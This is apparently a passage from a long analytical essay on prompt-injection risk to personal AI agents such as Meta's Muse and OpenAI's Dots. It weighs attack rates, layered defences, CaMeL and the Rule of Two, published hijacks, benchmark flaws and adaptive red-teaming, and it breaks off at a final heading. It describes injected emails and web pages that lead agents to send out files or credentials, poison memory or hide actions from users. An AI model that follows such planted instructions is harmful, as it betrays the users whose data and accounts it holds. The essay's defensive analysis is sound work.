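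Google expects the balance to shift soon, because criminals are automating their work with agents and because more capable agents are more valuable targets. This is mostly a forecast, based on a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, and those attempts were still mostly crude. It is easier to show that agents are becoming more valuable targets, since Muse already shops with its users' money.

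Criminals also seem willing to use AI systems when those are the easiest way in. In June 2026 Willison wrote about hackers who took over well-known people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot for access. He thought the attack was so simple that it hardly counted as prompt injection, and the chatbot belonged to Meta, not the victims. Still, badly designed permissions were enough to make an AI system easier to attack than a password.

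### Attackers have to guess the set-up

Researchers who demonstrate an attack usually know which agent will read their text, what tools it has and whether it asks before acting, but a criminal who emails strangers knows none of this.

An attack's success rate can be much lower in use than in tests. As an invented example, suppose an attack works in 2% of tests, one email recipient in ten has an agent that reads mail, half of those agents have the tool the attacker needs, and a fifth of those act without asking the user. The attack would then work on one email in 5,000, a hundredth of the test rate. Some risk would remain, because a million emails would still produce 200 compromises.

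Thacker's argument also depends on settings. He regards injection as only a way of delivering an attack, because an injected email does little damage if the product requires the user's approval to send mail and doesn't let the model open arbitrary web addresses. In chasepd's example, an attacker can steal a programmer's private code only if the programmer opens a stranger's project in an AI tool that has access to that code. The programmer must also have let the tool fetch the code and send data out without approval, or be approving every request blindly.

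Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies to Thacker that companies may have to accept the risk for now but shouldn't dismiss it as background noise. Much of this dispute is about the word "vulnerability". Both writers want developers to reduce the harm an injection can do, as do those who call the problem unsolved.

A public trial gives the argument some support. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an OpenClaw agent a secret to keep and inviting strangers to extract it by email. In three days 1,600 people sent 4,000 messages, and by June 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, all without success. The participants had less to guess than a criminal would, because they knew what they were looking for and that an agent would read their emails.

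In other ways the trial was easier for the defender than daily use. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and was explicitly told not to reveal the secret or run commands because of an email. After about 500 messages it noted that it was probably the subject of a security exercise and began skipping emails that looked like attacks. In an ordinary inbox, a single hostile message arrives among hundreds of honest ones, some of which the owner wants the agent to act on. Most participants also sent isolated messages, and Irarrázaval thinks someone who patiently exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. Willison (2026) takes the result as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder, though he still wouldn't rely on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage.

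A journalist at Android Authority got the opposite result with his own OpenClaw assistant. He had asked it to summarise his mail, and a single email from an unfamiliar address made it send out bank details. Set-up clearly matters, but this attack needed little inside knowledge. The journalist knew the bank details were there, but a stranger could have guessed that.

Attackers should also find it easier to guess how an agent is set up as more people use the same few products. OpenClaw's owners choose their own combinations of models, tools and settings, while Muse's users share one product that an attacker can study by opening an account, although they still choose what to connect to it. This is an inference from how the products work, and there is no evidence yet that criminals are exploiting it.

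The people who argue that the practical risk is low make exceptions for agents like Muse and Dots. chasepd makes an exception for systems that can do a lot and act without the user watching, and he advises against using AI browsers. Schulhoff's main exception is an assistant that reads and sends email. Their low risk estimates are for AI products in general, most of which can do far less than a personal agent.

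### Attackers ignore most known flaws

Software companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of security flaws a year, and attackers currently use only about 1% to 6% of them, depending on what one counts. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identifies 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same months, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

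The two groups of flaws only partly overlap. According to the full version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), about 30% of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack. Estimating the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw requires the share of flaws that are exploited at any point in their lifetime. Empirical Security (2026), which develops a system for predicting exploitation, puts that share at about 2.5%. An older and broader measure, from Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, puts it at about 6%.

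AI has not changed this pattern much so far. According to VulnCheck, attackers are known to have used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help. Anthropic's Project Glasswing reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 have been published as flaws and one has been used in a confirmed attack.

By analogy, criminals will probably never use most of the attacks that researchers demonstrate on agents, especially once vendors have fixed them, so a new demonstration is not by itself a good reason to expect a disaster. The analogy is much weaker for prompt injection as a whole, which is a type of flaw found in many products rather than a single entry in a vulnerability database. SQL injection, another such type, did great damage regardless of how many individual flaws attackers ignored.

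A small share of flaws can also cause a lot of harm. CIO Dive reports, from VulnCheck's figures for 2025, that attackers used less than 1% of flaws but did so faster and on a larger scale than before. Agents are also already a target, and VulnCheck now lists them among the AI products with known exploitation. These two parts of the reply rest on evidence, but the claim that attackers will turn to agents in earnest once enough people own one is a plausible forecast.

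### When precautions cost more than attacks

If attacks are rare, precautions can do more harm than the attacks they prevent. Herley made this argument about ordinary security advice in 2009, because every user spends time on a precaution each day but only a few are ever attacked. In his example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. That averages six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. He estimated that if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses from phishing.

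The same calculation applies to an agent that asks for approval. In the invented example of 2.5 million daily Muse users, the expected loss of $50 a day is $0.00002 per user. Herley values users' time at $14.50 an hour, so this loss would justify about five thousandths of a second of checking a day. If agents are attacked in one session in 100 instead of one in 100,000, the loss rises to two cents per user, which justifies about five seconds, perhaps enough to read one request properly. Whether it is worth asking Ines for approval every day therefore depends on the attack rate, which is disputed.

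Herley also found that, as far as he could determine, every warning users saw about a website's security certificate was a false alarm. Similarly, nearly all of an agent's approval requests concern something the user wants. People who approve out of habit are therefore almost always right, which makes it less surprising that so few of Anthropic's paid testers refused the dangerous command.

The argument is weaker where losses are hard to undo. Herley points out that American rules limit a bank customer's liability to $50 for an unauthorised transfer reported within two days, but there is no comparable remedy for a leaked medical record. His averages are also a poor guide for someone like a journalist whose mailbox an attacker is determined to read, for whom a minute a day spent on security may be well worth it. And because he counts the effort security demands of users, his calculation is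 a weak argument against restrictions that the provider builds in and users never notice.

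## The case that layered defences make broad permissions acceptable

OpenAI and Meta accept that an injected instruction will sometimes fool their models, but they sell agents with broad permissions because they think several imperfect barriers can together make the risk small enough to accept. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Most of the barriers run in the background and take none of the user's time, so Herley's objection to daily precautions doesn't apply to them.

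Meta's staff used Muse from early 2026. Sheasha admits that giving it access to their inboxes and letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned", and says that most of the project's work went into making Muse safer.

### How weak barriers add up

Suppose an attack has to pass three barriers, and each stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. If the barriers fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A fourth such barrier would make it one in 10,000. Layering defences is attractive when nobody knows how to build a single barrier that always holds.

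Real barriers often fail together, however. For barriers A, B and C, the general formula is

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

If all three are language models trained on similar examples, an email that fools A is more likely than usual to fool B and C. If the chance is 50% for each, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the attacks get through, which is one in 40, or 25 times as many as before.

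Designers therefore try to combine different kinds of barrier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes probabilistic controls from deterministic ones. Training a model to refuse is probabilistic because it works only most of the time. A limit on which servers the agent's computer can contact is deterministic, so it still holds if an email persuades the agent to try a blocked server.

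Willison says "defense in depth" always sounds good, but he worries that it creates a false sense of security. If defences make an attack harder but still possible, he expects somebody to carry it out.

### Training the model and screening what it reads

The model is the first defence against injected instructions. Meta trained Muse's model to recognise prompt injection. OpenAI retrained the model behind its Atlas browser agent after the company's automated attacker discovered a new class of attacks. If this training works, Ines's agent mentions the stranger's odd request in its summary and does not change the seating plan.

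Training is less effective against attackers who use persuasion instead of blunt commands. OpenAI says the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the trials.

Muse also has a separate set of models and classifiers that inspect what enters and leaves the main model. They run outside the part of the machine where the agent works, which should make it harder for a hijacked agent to interfere with them. OpenAI doubts that screening can do much by itself, because spotting a well-written injection is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, whether a request to forward the seating plan is an attack depends on whether it came from the bride or a stranger. The Frontier Model Forum is a little more positive and says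 detectors can reduce attackers' success rates, but it advises developers not to rely on detection alone.

### A separate computer and hidden passwords

Meta divides each Muse user's virtual machine in two. The agent, its tools and the user's working files are in an isolated part that Sheasha calls a cell. The stored credentials and the security services are outside it, and even full administrator rights inside the cell give no administrator rights on the rest of the machine. OpenAI gives each Dot its own computer and describes a protected workspace. OpenAI also runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally, and for these it combines a sandbox with automated review, a separate identity for the agent and records of what the agent does.

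If an agent runs a harmful program, isolation should stop the program from reaching another user's agent or services outside the cell. It doesn't protect files already inside the cell or accounts the agent has permission to use. In the hypothetical attack on Ines, the agent sent the seating plan from her own mail account, which it could have done even if it were perfectly isolated. The Mac version of Muse also weakens the separation if the user agrees to give the agent access to files and messages on their own computer.

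Muse's agent never holds the real credentials for the services it uses. It works with stand-in tokens, and a program called Sentinel, which runs outside the cell, swaps in the real credentials as a request leaves the machine. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its mail credentials should get nothing usable, and can't log in later from elsewhere. But the agent can still send mail, so the attacker can use the account for as long as the agent follows the attacker's instructions. OpenAI lists secure sign-ins among the protections for Dots, but any sign-in that lets an agent act in an account also lets an attacker who controls the agent act there.

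### A check before the agent acts

Sentinel is also Muse's main check on actions. It examines network traffic and actions in connected services before they leave the machine, and it can require the user's approval. The agent cannot override it. A Dot also has to pass a separate check before it acts.

ChatGPT has a narrower check called Safe Url, based on a software security technique called source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data or opening a link. An attacker needs both. Safe Url checks for sinks by detecting when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to do the task.

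An agent's actions are usually easier to judge than the text it reads. Sending Ines's file to an address she has never written to looks suspicious even if the email that prompted it was polite. But judging an action also requires knowing what she wanted. If she asks the agent to send the file to her venue, and a stranger's email has supplied a false address for the venue, the action fits her request but the file goes to the wrong person. OpenAI describes its link check as one layer among several and warns that it doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

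Memory makes checking harder because the email that planted a false note may no longer be visible when the agent acts on that note. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can retain a corrupted memory indefinitely.

The best public figures on an automated check come from OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies any action reaching outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

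The reviewer cut 720 interruptions to three, but how much security it provided is less clear. Trębacz and colleagues write that it catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", which implies that it misses others, and the illustration doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Programmers' routine work is also a poor guide to how such a reviewer performs when someone is trying to deceive it. If the reviewer reads the same untrusted content as the agent, an attacker can use that content to try to deceive both.

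### Rules and approvals

Users can set limits too. In Muse, they choose the level of access for each service. Dots have Custom Rules, and according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users decide what a Dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. A rule against sending files to new addresses would have protected Ines without prompting her that morning. Such a rule is firmer if ordinary software enforces it, because software would apply it every time, whereas a model might treat an unusual case as an exception.

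People find it hard to set these limits well. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people recruited online to train an imaginary personal assistant and decide which of their data it could share in situations involving health, finance and entertainment. The participants often granted too much or too little, and fewer of them allowed automatic sharing when the agent made mistakes.

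Each person's choices were fairly consistent, and often similar to other people's. The researchers therefore built a model to predict them, so that software could answer most permission requests for the user. The model was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% without data on the person's earlier choices. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4% but left the other decisions unmade.

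An accuracy of 85.1% means about one decision in seven is wrong. Some of those errors are harmless refusals, but others release data the user would have kept private. The study also measured what people say they want in imagined situations, so it doesn't show whether they would keep reading requests if they received dozens a week.

There seem to be no public figures on how often owners of Muse or Dots approve requests without reading them. The most relevant evidence is still Anthropic's test, in which few of the paid testers refused the dangerous command. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned that requests people click through create only an illusion of oversight.

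Too many approval requests can make an agent less safe. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules. In their illustration, a user who approved everything by hand would have faced 720 requests, and the automated reviewer denied only about one in 100 of them. A user who gets three requests instead may well read them. This is a good argument for combining the two barriers, though the user never sees a dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly approves.

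Muse also keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. Reading it could help Ines notice that a file was stolen and disconnect the agent, though it wouldn't bring the file back. Columbus found no equivalent record for companies whose staff connect Muse to work accounts, so a security team may not know there is anything to check.

### Letting ordinary code decide

Most of the barriers described so far depend on a model or a person judging correctly. A stricter approach instead uses ordinary code outside the model to track where each piece of data came from and decide where it may go. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and academic colleagues published in 2025.

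Suppose Ines asks her agent to send the seating plan to the address in the venue's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A language model that sees only her request writes a short program. The program finds the venue's latest email, extracts an address from it and sends the plan there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only the address.
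3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin and the people allowed to see it.
4. Before sending anything, the software compares the labels with a policy, such as one that lets the plan go only to people Ines has approved. If the address isn't on her list, it stops or asks her.

A stranger's email can't add a step to the program, because the first model finished writing the program before the email was opened. The Frontier Model Forum calls this guarantee deterministic because it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

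The guarantee reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

That seems an acceptable trade-off for protecting a bank account, but the drawback for a personal agent could be much greater. Ines may ask her agent to deal with the morning's mail, and no model can plan the steps before reading the mail. Handling open-ended requests like this is a large part of what Muse and Dots offer. CaMeL also can't tell whether an email is genuine. If Ines asks her agent to pay the florist's invoice and a criminal has sent a convincing fake, the program may pay the criminal, unless the policy restricts who can receive money. Someone has to write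 these policies, and strict ones bring back the approval requests.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, lists three properties of an agent: it processes untrusted content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these within one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers deleting files and buying things.

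A developer can satisfy the rule without removing an ability entirely. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting a mail agent process messages only from trusted senders, read only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. With the limit on recipients, Ines could keep most of the agent's help with her wedding, but she would have to approve a new caterer before the agent could write to them. No one seems to have measured how many tasks the Rule of Two prevents agents from doing. The rule also doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files may do damage without seeing any private data.

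Once its owner connects a mailbox, Muse has all three properties. Meta's own rule then requires it to be supervised, so its safety depends heavily on Sentinel and on the user's approvals. Muse's critics and defenders can both accept the rule but disagree about whether Sentinel is reliable enough to count as supervision.

### How the defences have held up

Researchers have defeated several of these barriers since Muse was in development. Some attacks used prompt injection, which misleads the model, and others used bugs in the code around it. Programmers can usually fix a bug completely, but retraining a model only makes a kind of injection less likely to work.

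Prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). The flaws that drew the most attention after the launch mainly involved something other than prompt injection.

Patrick Wardle found a bug in Muse's Mac app that required malware already on the computer, and Meta soon fixed it. He demonstrated it by using a hijacked Muse session to get the location of a linked iPhone. Columbus notes that the bug did not defeat the protections in Meta's cloud.

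*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a flaw in the isolation of Muse's virtual machines could have let a user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta fixed it just before launch. *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (The News International, 2026) reports that Meta also added clearer warnings after an outside researcher told it of a flaw that put users' personal data at risk. The two articles may describe the same flaw.

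In the most serious published case, the security company NebuSec showed on 20 November that a single web page could let an attacker take over a user's Muse agent. In a laboratory test, its researchers copied and altered the agent's conversations and memories, then reached the store of credentials for connected accounts. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they could also take over the user's cloud machine. Cornelißen's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that, according to NebuSec, the attack affected no real users and Meta closed the flaws before publication, but that Meta had not publicly confirmed this.

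Researchers from the security company Check Point got around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, also in November, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass and a Claude Dispatch Flaw* (2026).

This record is somewhat reassuring for the companies. Researchers found these flaws, the reported fixes were quick, and no victims are publicly known. Meta also pays up to $300,000 for a valid report. These cases are all demonstrations, so they don't show how many attackers tried.

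NebuSec's result is still a problem for the argument that layered barriers multiply protection. Meta had put the credentials outside the agent's cell and had Sentinel check outgoing traffic, yet the researchers reached the credentials, and no approval request appeared when the conversations were sent out. They combined three flaws, at least one of them in ordinary software, to get through barriers that were supposed to protect each other. Muse's cell and its security services share one machine, so an attacker who controls that machine threatens all of them.

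The case also qualifies the usual advice to prefer deterministic controls. An attacker can't use persuasive text to override a rule written in ordinary code, but the rule fails if the code contains a mistake. Each extra barrier adds code, some of which will have mistakes. I think deterministic controls are still the better foundation, because a fixed bug usually stays fixed.

### How much risk is acceptable

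Even defences that let some attacks through may be good enough if the agent is useful. Suppose Muse saves its user ten minutes a day, worth about $2.40 at Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour. In the more pessimistic of the two invented examples about Muse, attacks cost the average daily user two cents. The agent would be worth using even if losses were a hundred times higher. Someone who accepts these figures can agree that prompt injection is unsolved and still give the agent access to their mailbox.

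This calculation has two weaknesses. First, it compares the sum of small time savings with losses that may be permanent. Saving ten minutes a day for a year gives a user about 60 hours, which may not compensate for a stranger reading their medical records. Second, it treats losses as separate events. Millions of people use the same version of Muse, so a criminal who found a chain like NebuSec's before Meta did could use it against many of them in a short time, though Meta could also repair all their cloud machines at once.

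Letting an agent read a calendar or compare quotes exposes little, and the existing layers of defence are probably adequate for most people. Letting it send money to new recipients without asking is much harder to justify on present evidence, because the money can go to an attacker if the model and the check on its actions each fail once. A product can give an agent broad access to information and still require approval for the few actions its owner can't undo.

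The companies also have different incentives from their users. A card issuer that tolerates some fraud usually refunds its customers, so it pays for much of the fraud its filters miss. If an agent forwards Ines's tax return to a criminal, Meta or OpenAI may lose some of her trust, but she has to deal with the identity theft.

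## Do tests of agents predict what happens in use?

An attack success rate from a test estimates the chance that an attack succeeds, which is one factor in the loss formula. Rates published for agents in 2026 range from 0% to more than 80%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between agents, but much of it comes from which attacks the researchers chose, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as a success.

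### Mapping where an attack can go

Analysts often start by mapping which parts of a system trust which others. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, maps web browsers with a built-in agent. It divides them and what they connect to into four zones: the agent's conversation and working notes, the servers that run the model, the websites where the user has accounts, and the rest of the internet.

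Problems arise when data moves between the conversation, the user's accounts and the open internet without a check. Outside text and private data from the user's accounts can enter the conversation. Data can also move from the conversation into those accounts, for example when the agent logs the user in somewhere, or go out to the open internet.

The harm an attack can do depends on which crossings a product allows. Text from outside is enough to make an agent give a false answer. If data can also leave, an attacker can obtain the conversation. If the agent also has access to private data, all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" are present. The map adds to these the flow back into the user's accounts, which can do harm even if nothing is stolen.

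Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks on several browsers with AI agents and proposed a rule to limit which sites an agent can contact. The browser would list every site whose content has entered the conversation. With one site on the list, the agent could contact only that site. With two or more, it could contact none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model. For example, an agent could read a florist's page and order flowers there, but if it also opened a caterer's page, it could no longer order from either.

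In June 2026, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* applied similar reasoning on a larger scale, to 100 agents. The reviewers scored each agent on ten routes an attack can take, six factors that determine how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and five components of its defences. They rated only 11% of the agents as both capable and well defended, and found the lethal trifecta in nearly all 100.

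Adversa AI scored agents using public evidence about each product. Such scores can show that an attack route exists, but not how often the model would follow instructions in a hostile document. The review therefore does not establish Adversa AI's conclusion that one such document can compromise almost any agent in production. The reviewers also found no public evidence for 83% of the defences that makers claim. Some of those defences may work well, and a maker that publishes little probably looks worse than it deserves. Adversa AI describes the rating as independent in its announcement, *AIRQ* (2026), but it sells AI security and led the work, with contributors from OWASP and other organisations.

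### Attacks as a series of stages

Security specialists have long described break-ins as a "kill chain", a series of stages that a defender can interrupt at any point. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapt the idea to prompt injection. They use "promptware" for injected text that does the work of malware, and they distinguish seven stages:

1. Initial access: the text reaches the model.
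2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked agent finds out what it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives in the agent's memory or in files it will read again.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends the agent new orders.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other apps, accounts or people.
7. Action on objective: the agent steals the data, moves the money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

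An attack can skip stages. The stranger's email to Ines needed little more than access and action, because her agent forwards files every day.

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the attack stages they reached. In their table, 22 passed through four or more stages (the abstract gives at least 21), and none through more than five. Only two kept control of the agent through prompts alone, by having it fetch new instructions.

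The paper presents this as an evolution from simple tricks to malware. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since. Attacks have clearly become more elaborate than in 2023, but the later rise from 58% to 71% could easily be chance. Most of the cases are demonstrations, and the researchers picked prominent ones, which probably favours long, ingenious attacks.

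Most tests end when the agent finishes one task, but in 12 of the 21 most recent cases in the catalogue, the attack left something behind that could act later. A test that resets the agent after every task would record such an attack as unsuccessful if the harm came the next day.

### Tests with planted instructions

Benchmarks test agents in trials. AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark on which CaMeL lowered task completion by seven percentage points, established the design that others followed. Each trial pairs a task the user wants done with one an attacker wants done. The agent works in a simulated environment, where something it reads contains the attacker's instruction. Software then checks which of the tasks the agent carried out.

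AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. The completion rates matter because an agent could avoid all email attacks by refusing to open any email, but it would then fail at tasks that require reading email.

More recent benchmarks use longer tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) combines 40 such tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tests 19 models in 41,824 trials that included an attack. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agent did. More capable models were not necessarily more resistant. Models rarely refused an injected instruction openly, so users would often have had no warning.

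Even a large benchmark can report a badly wrong attack success rate. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one and found that it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. Suppose an email tells Ines's agent to write to a stranger, and the agent ignores it and writes to the florist, as she asked. The benchmark would count this as a successful attack because the agent sent an email. When Shaw rescored the same 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (three runs).

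The audited benchmark also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 planted instructions but counted each as a trial. Before the errors were corrected, the measured attack success rate against one small model was 62.8%. After the correction, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 trials and never followed it.

Shaw is a single researcher who examined one benchmark, so nobody knows how common such mistakes are. With zero successes in 43 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% at the usual 95% confidence, since the upper limit after *n* trials without a success is about 3/*n*. Shaw doesn't treat the low figures as proof of safety, because the attacks were fixed in advance.

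### When the attacker adapts

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, as *AutoPI* (2026) points out, and fixed sets become outdated. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, used to include two older injection tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops both because almost all recent models passed them.

In an adaptive attack, the tester adjusts the attack to the particular defence, using knowledge of how it works or learning from repeated attempts. This adjustment makes a large difference. Shaw cites earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke eight published defences and succeeded more than half the time. Researchers at CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, concluded from their experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive.

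An unfamiliar attack can change a test's result. Nassi (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tried a new kind of injected instruction on nine commercial products, most of them programming agents, with 30 trials each. It succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product. A plainly worded instruction with the same aim succeeded in at most one of the 30 trials (3%) on any product, so a tester who had used only that version would have called all nine products safe.

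In contests, people devise the attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models acting as email assistants, shopping bots and other agents. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. This condition makes sense for personal agents, because users can limit the damage if their agent tells them what it has done.

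The results of a contest depend heavily on what is counted. According to a summary of a talk by Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, attackers in Gray Swan's arena achieved a 100% success rate against 50 agents, with one violation every 25 chats. Both figures can be correct if the 100% means that every agent was eventually broken, while about 4% of individual chats ended in a violation. The 100% figure is more relevant to a journalist with a determined enemy, while the rate per chat is closer to the risk for someone who occasionally receives an injected email.

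Automated attackers may also be stronger than people by now. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of an earlier prompt injection contest. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants, according to IT Brief UK. A model that does well against people has therefore not yet been tested against the strongest attacks, though OpenAI has not released GPT-Red.

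Attackers, models and set-ups all vary between these tests, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in results. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time. The method was developed in a study of 14 models.

### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Automated attack tools produce thousands of successful injections, and developers train their models on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *PIPETTE* whether a larger collection of these attacks makes an agent safer. They ran two published attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

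The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with a highest attack success rate of 47.5%, against 27.5% for the other. The same happened in three of the four combinations of model and training method they tried.

Their explanation is that the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it is rewarded for reusing it in different words. Both tools include checks to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, so a reworded attack can pass as new. He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each attack, and measured how well each collection accounted for attacks from elsewhere. For both tools, that measure stopped improving early, even as the collections grew.

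The evidence for this is still limited. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the main result is 19 hijacked tasks out of 40, compared with 11, and that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The models are also far smaller than the ones behind Muse and Dots. But the mechanism is plausible for any attacker rewarded only for success.

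If it holds more widely, the number of attacks a model has resisted is a poor measure of how much testing it has had. If Anthropic's 720 failed attempts on Claude Code were independent, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4% (3/720). But if they used only 20 different techniques (a hypothetical number), they would count as roughly 20 trials for estimating how often a new technique would succeed. The upper limit would then be nearer 15% (3/20).

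Outsiders usually can't do this calculation with real numbers. According to *AutoPI*, the field has no shared list of injection techniques for comparing attackers, benchmarks and defences. When Google tests Gemini 4, it rewards its automated attacker for finding novel techniques, but it has not published how many techniques its tests cover.

He and colleagues also built an attack tool that earns extra reward for finding a new technique, and trained agents on what it found. Ready-made attacks almost never worked on those agents, but attacks that kept changing over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

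### What a score of 97.13% measures

OpenAI's card gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 99.79% for resisting indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Astra scores 99.99% for resisting direct injection. These results are relevant to personal agents because Dots ran on Astra when they launched.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol reportedly scores 97.13% on defense against indirect injection, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes both figures from a blog's account of OpenAI's system card.

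OpenAI's measure is the "defender success rate averaged per defender query". The defender is the model under attack, so the score is roughly the share of individual attempts that it resisted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* stresses that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

Repeated attempts make a successful attack more likely, as with the defence that stops 99% of attempts. If each attempt against GPT-6 Sol has a 2.87% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9713¹⁰, or about 25%.

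| Independent tries | At least one success, GPT-6 Sol (97.13%) | At least one success, GPT-6 Astra (99.79%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 2% |
| 100 | 95% | 19% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 88% |

Both models score very well, but an attacker would need only about 24 independent tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once against Sol, compared with about 330 against Astra. At such high scores, even a few tenths of a percentage point matter. The share of successful tries fell from 3.77% for Astra's predecessor to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18.

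OpenAI uses a stricter count elsewhere in the same card. In its test of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help over several turns of conversation, the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. This measures the effect of persistence directly, so there is no need to assume that the attempts are independent.

The score also depends on the attacker. OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red. It says that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections made the model highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. That is a real improvement, but part of any high score on this test may come from resistance specific to GPT-Red.

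Comparisons between companies have the same difficulty. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, works on recorded sessions of programming and personal agents, some of them run in OpenClaw. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Shade but advises caution in comparing models, because Gray Swan trained it against Anthropic's Claude models. It may well do worse against other models, which would then look safer than they are.

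Scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next generation of models, on 17 November.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

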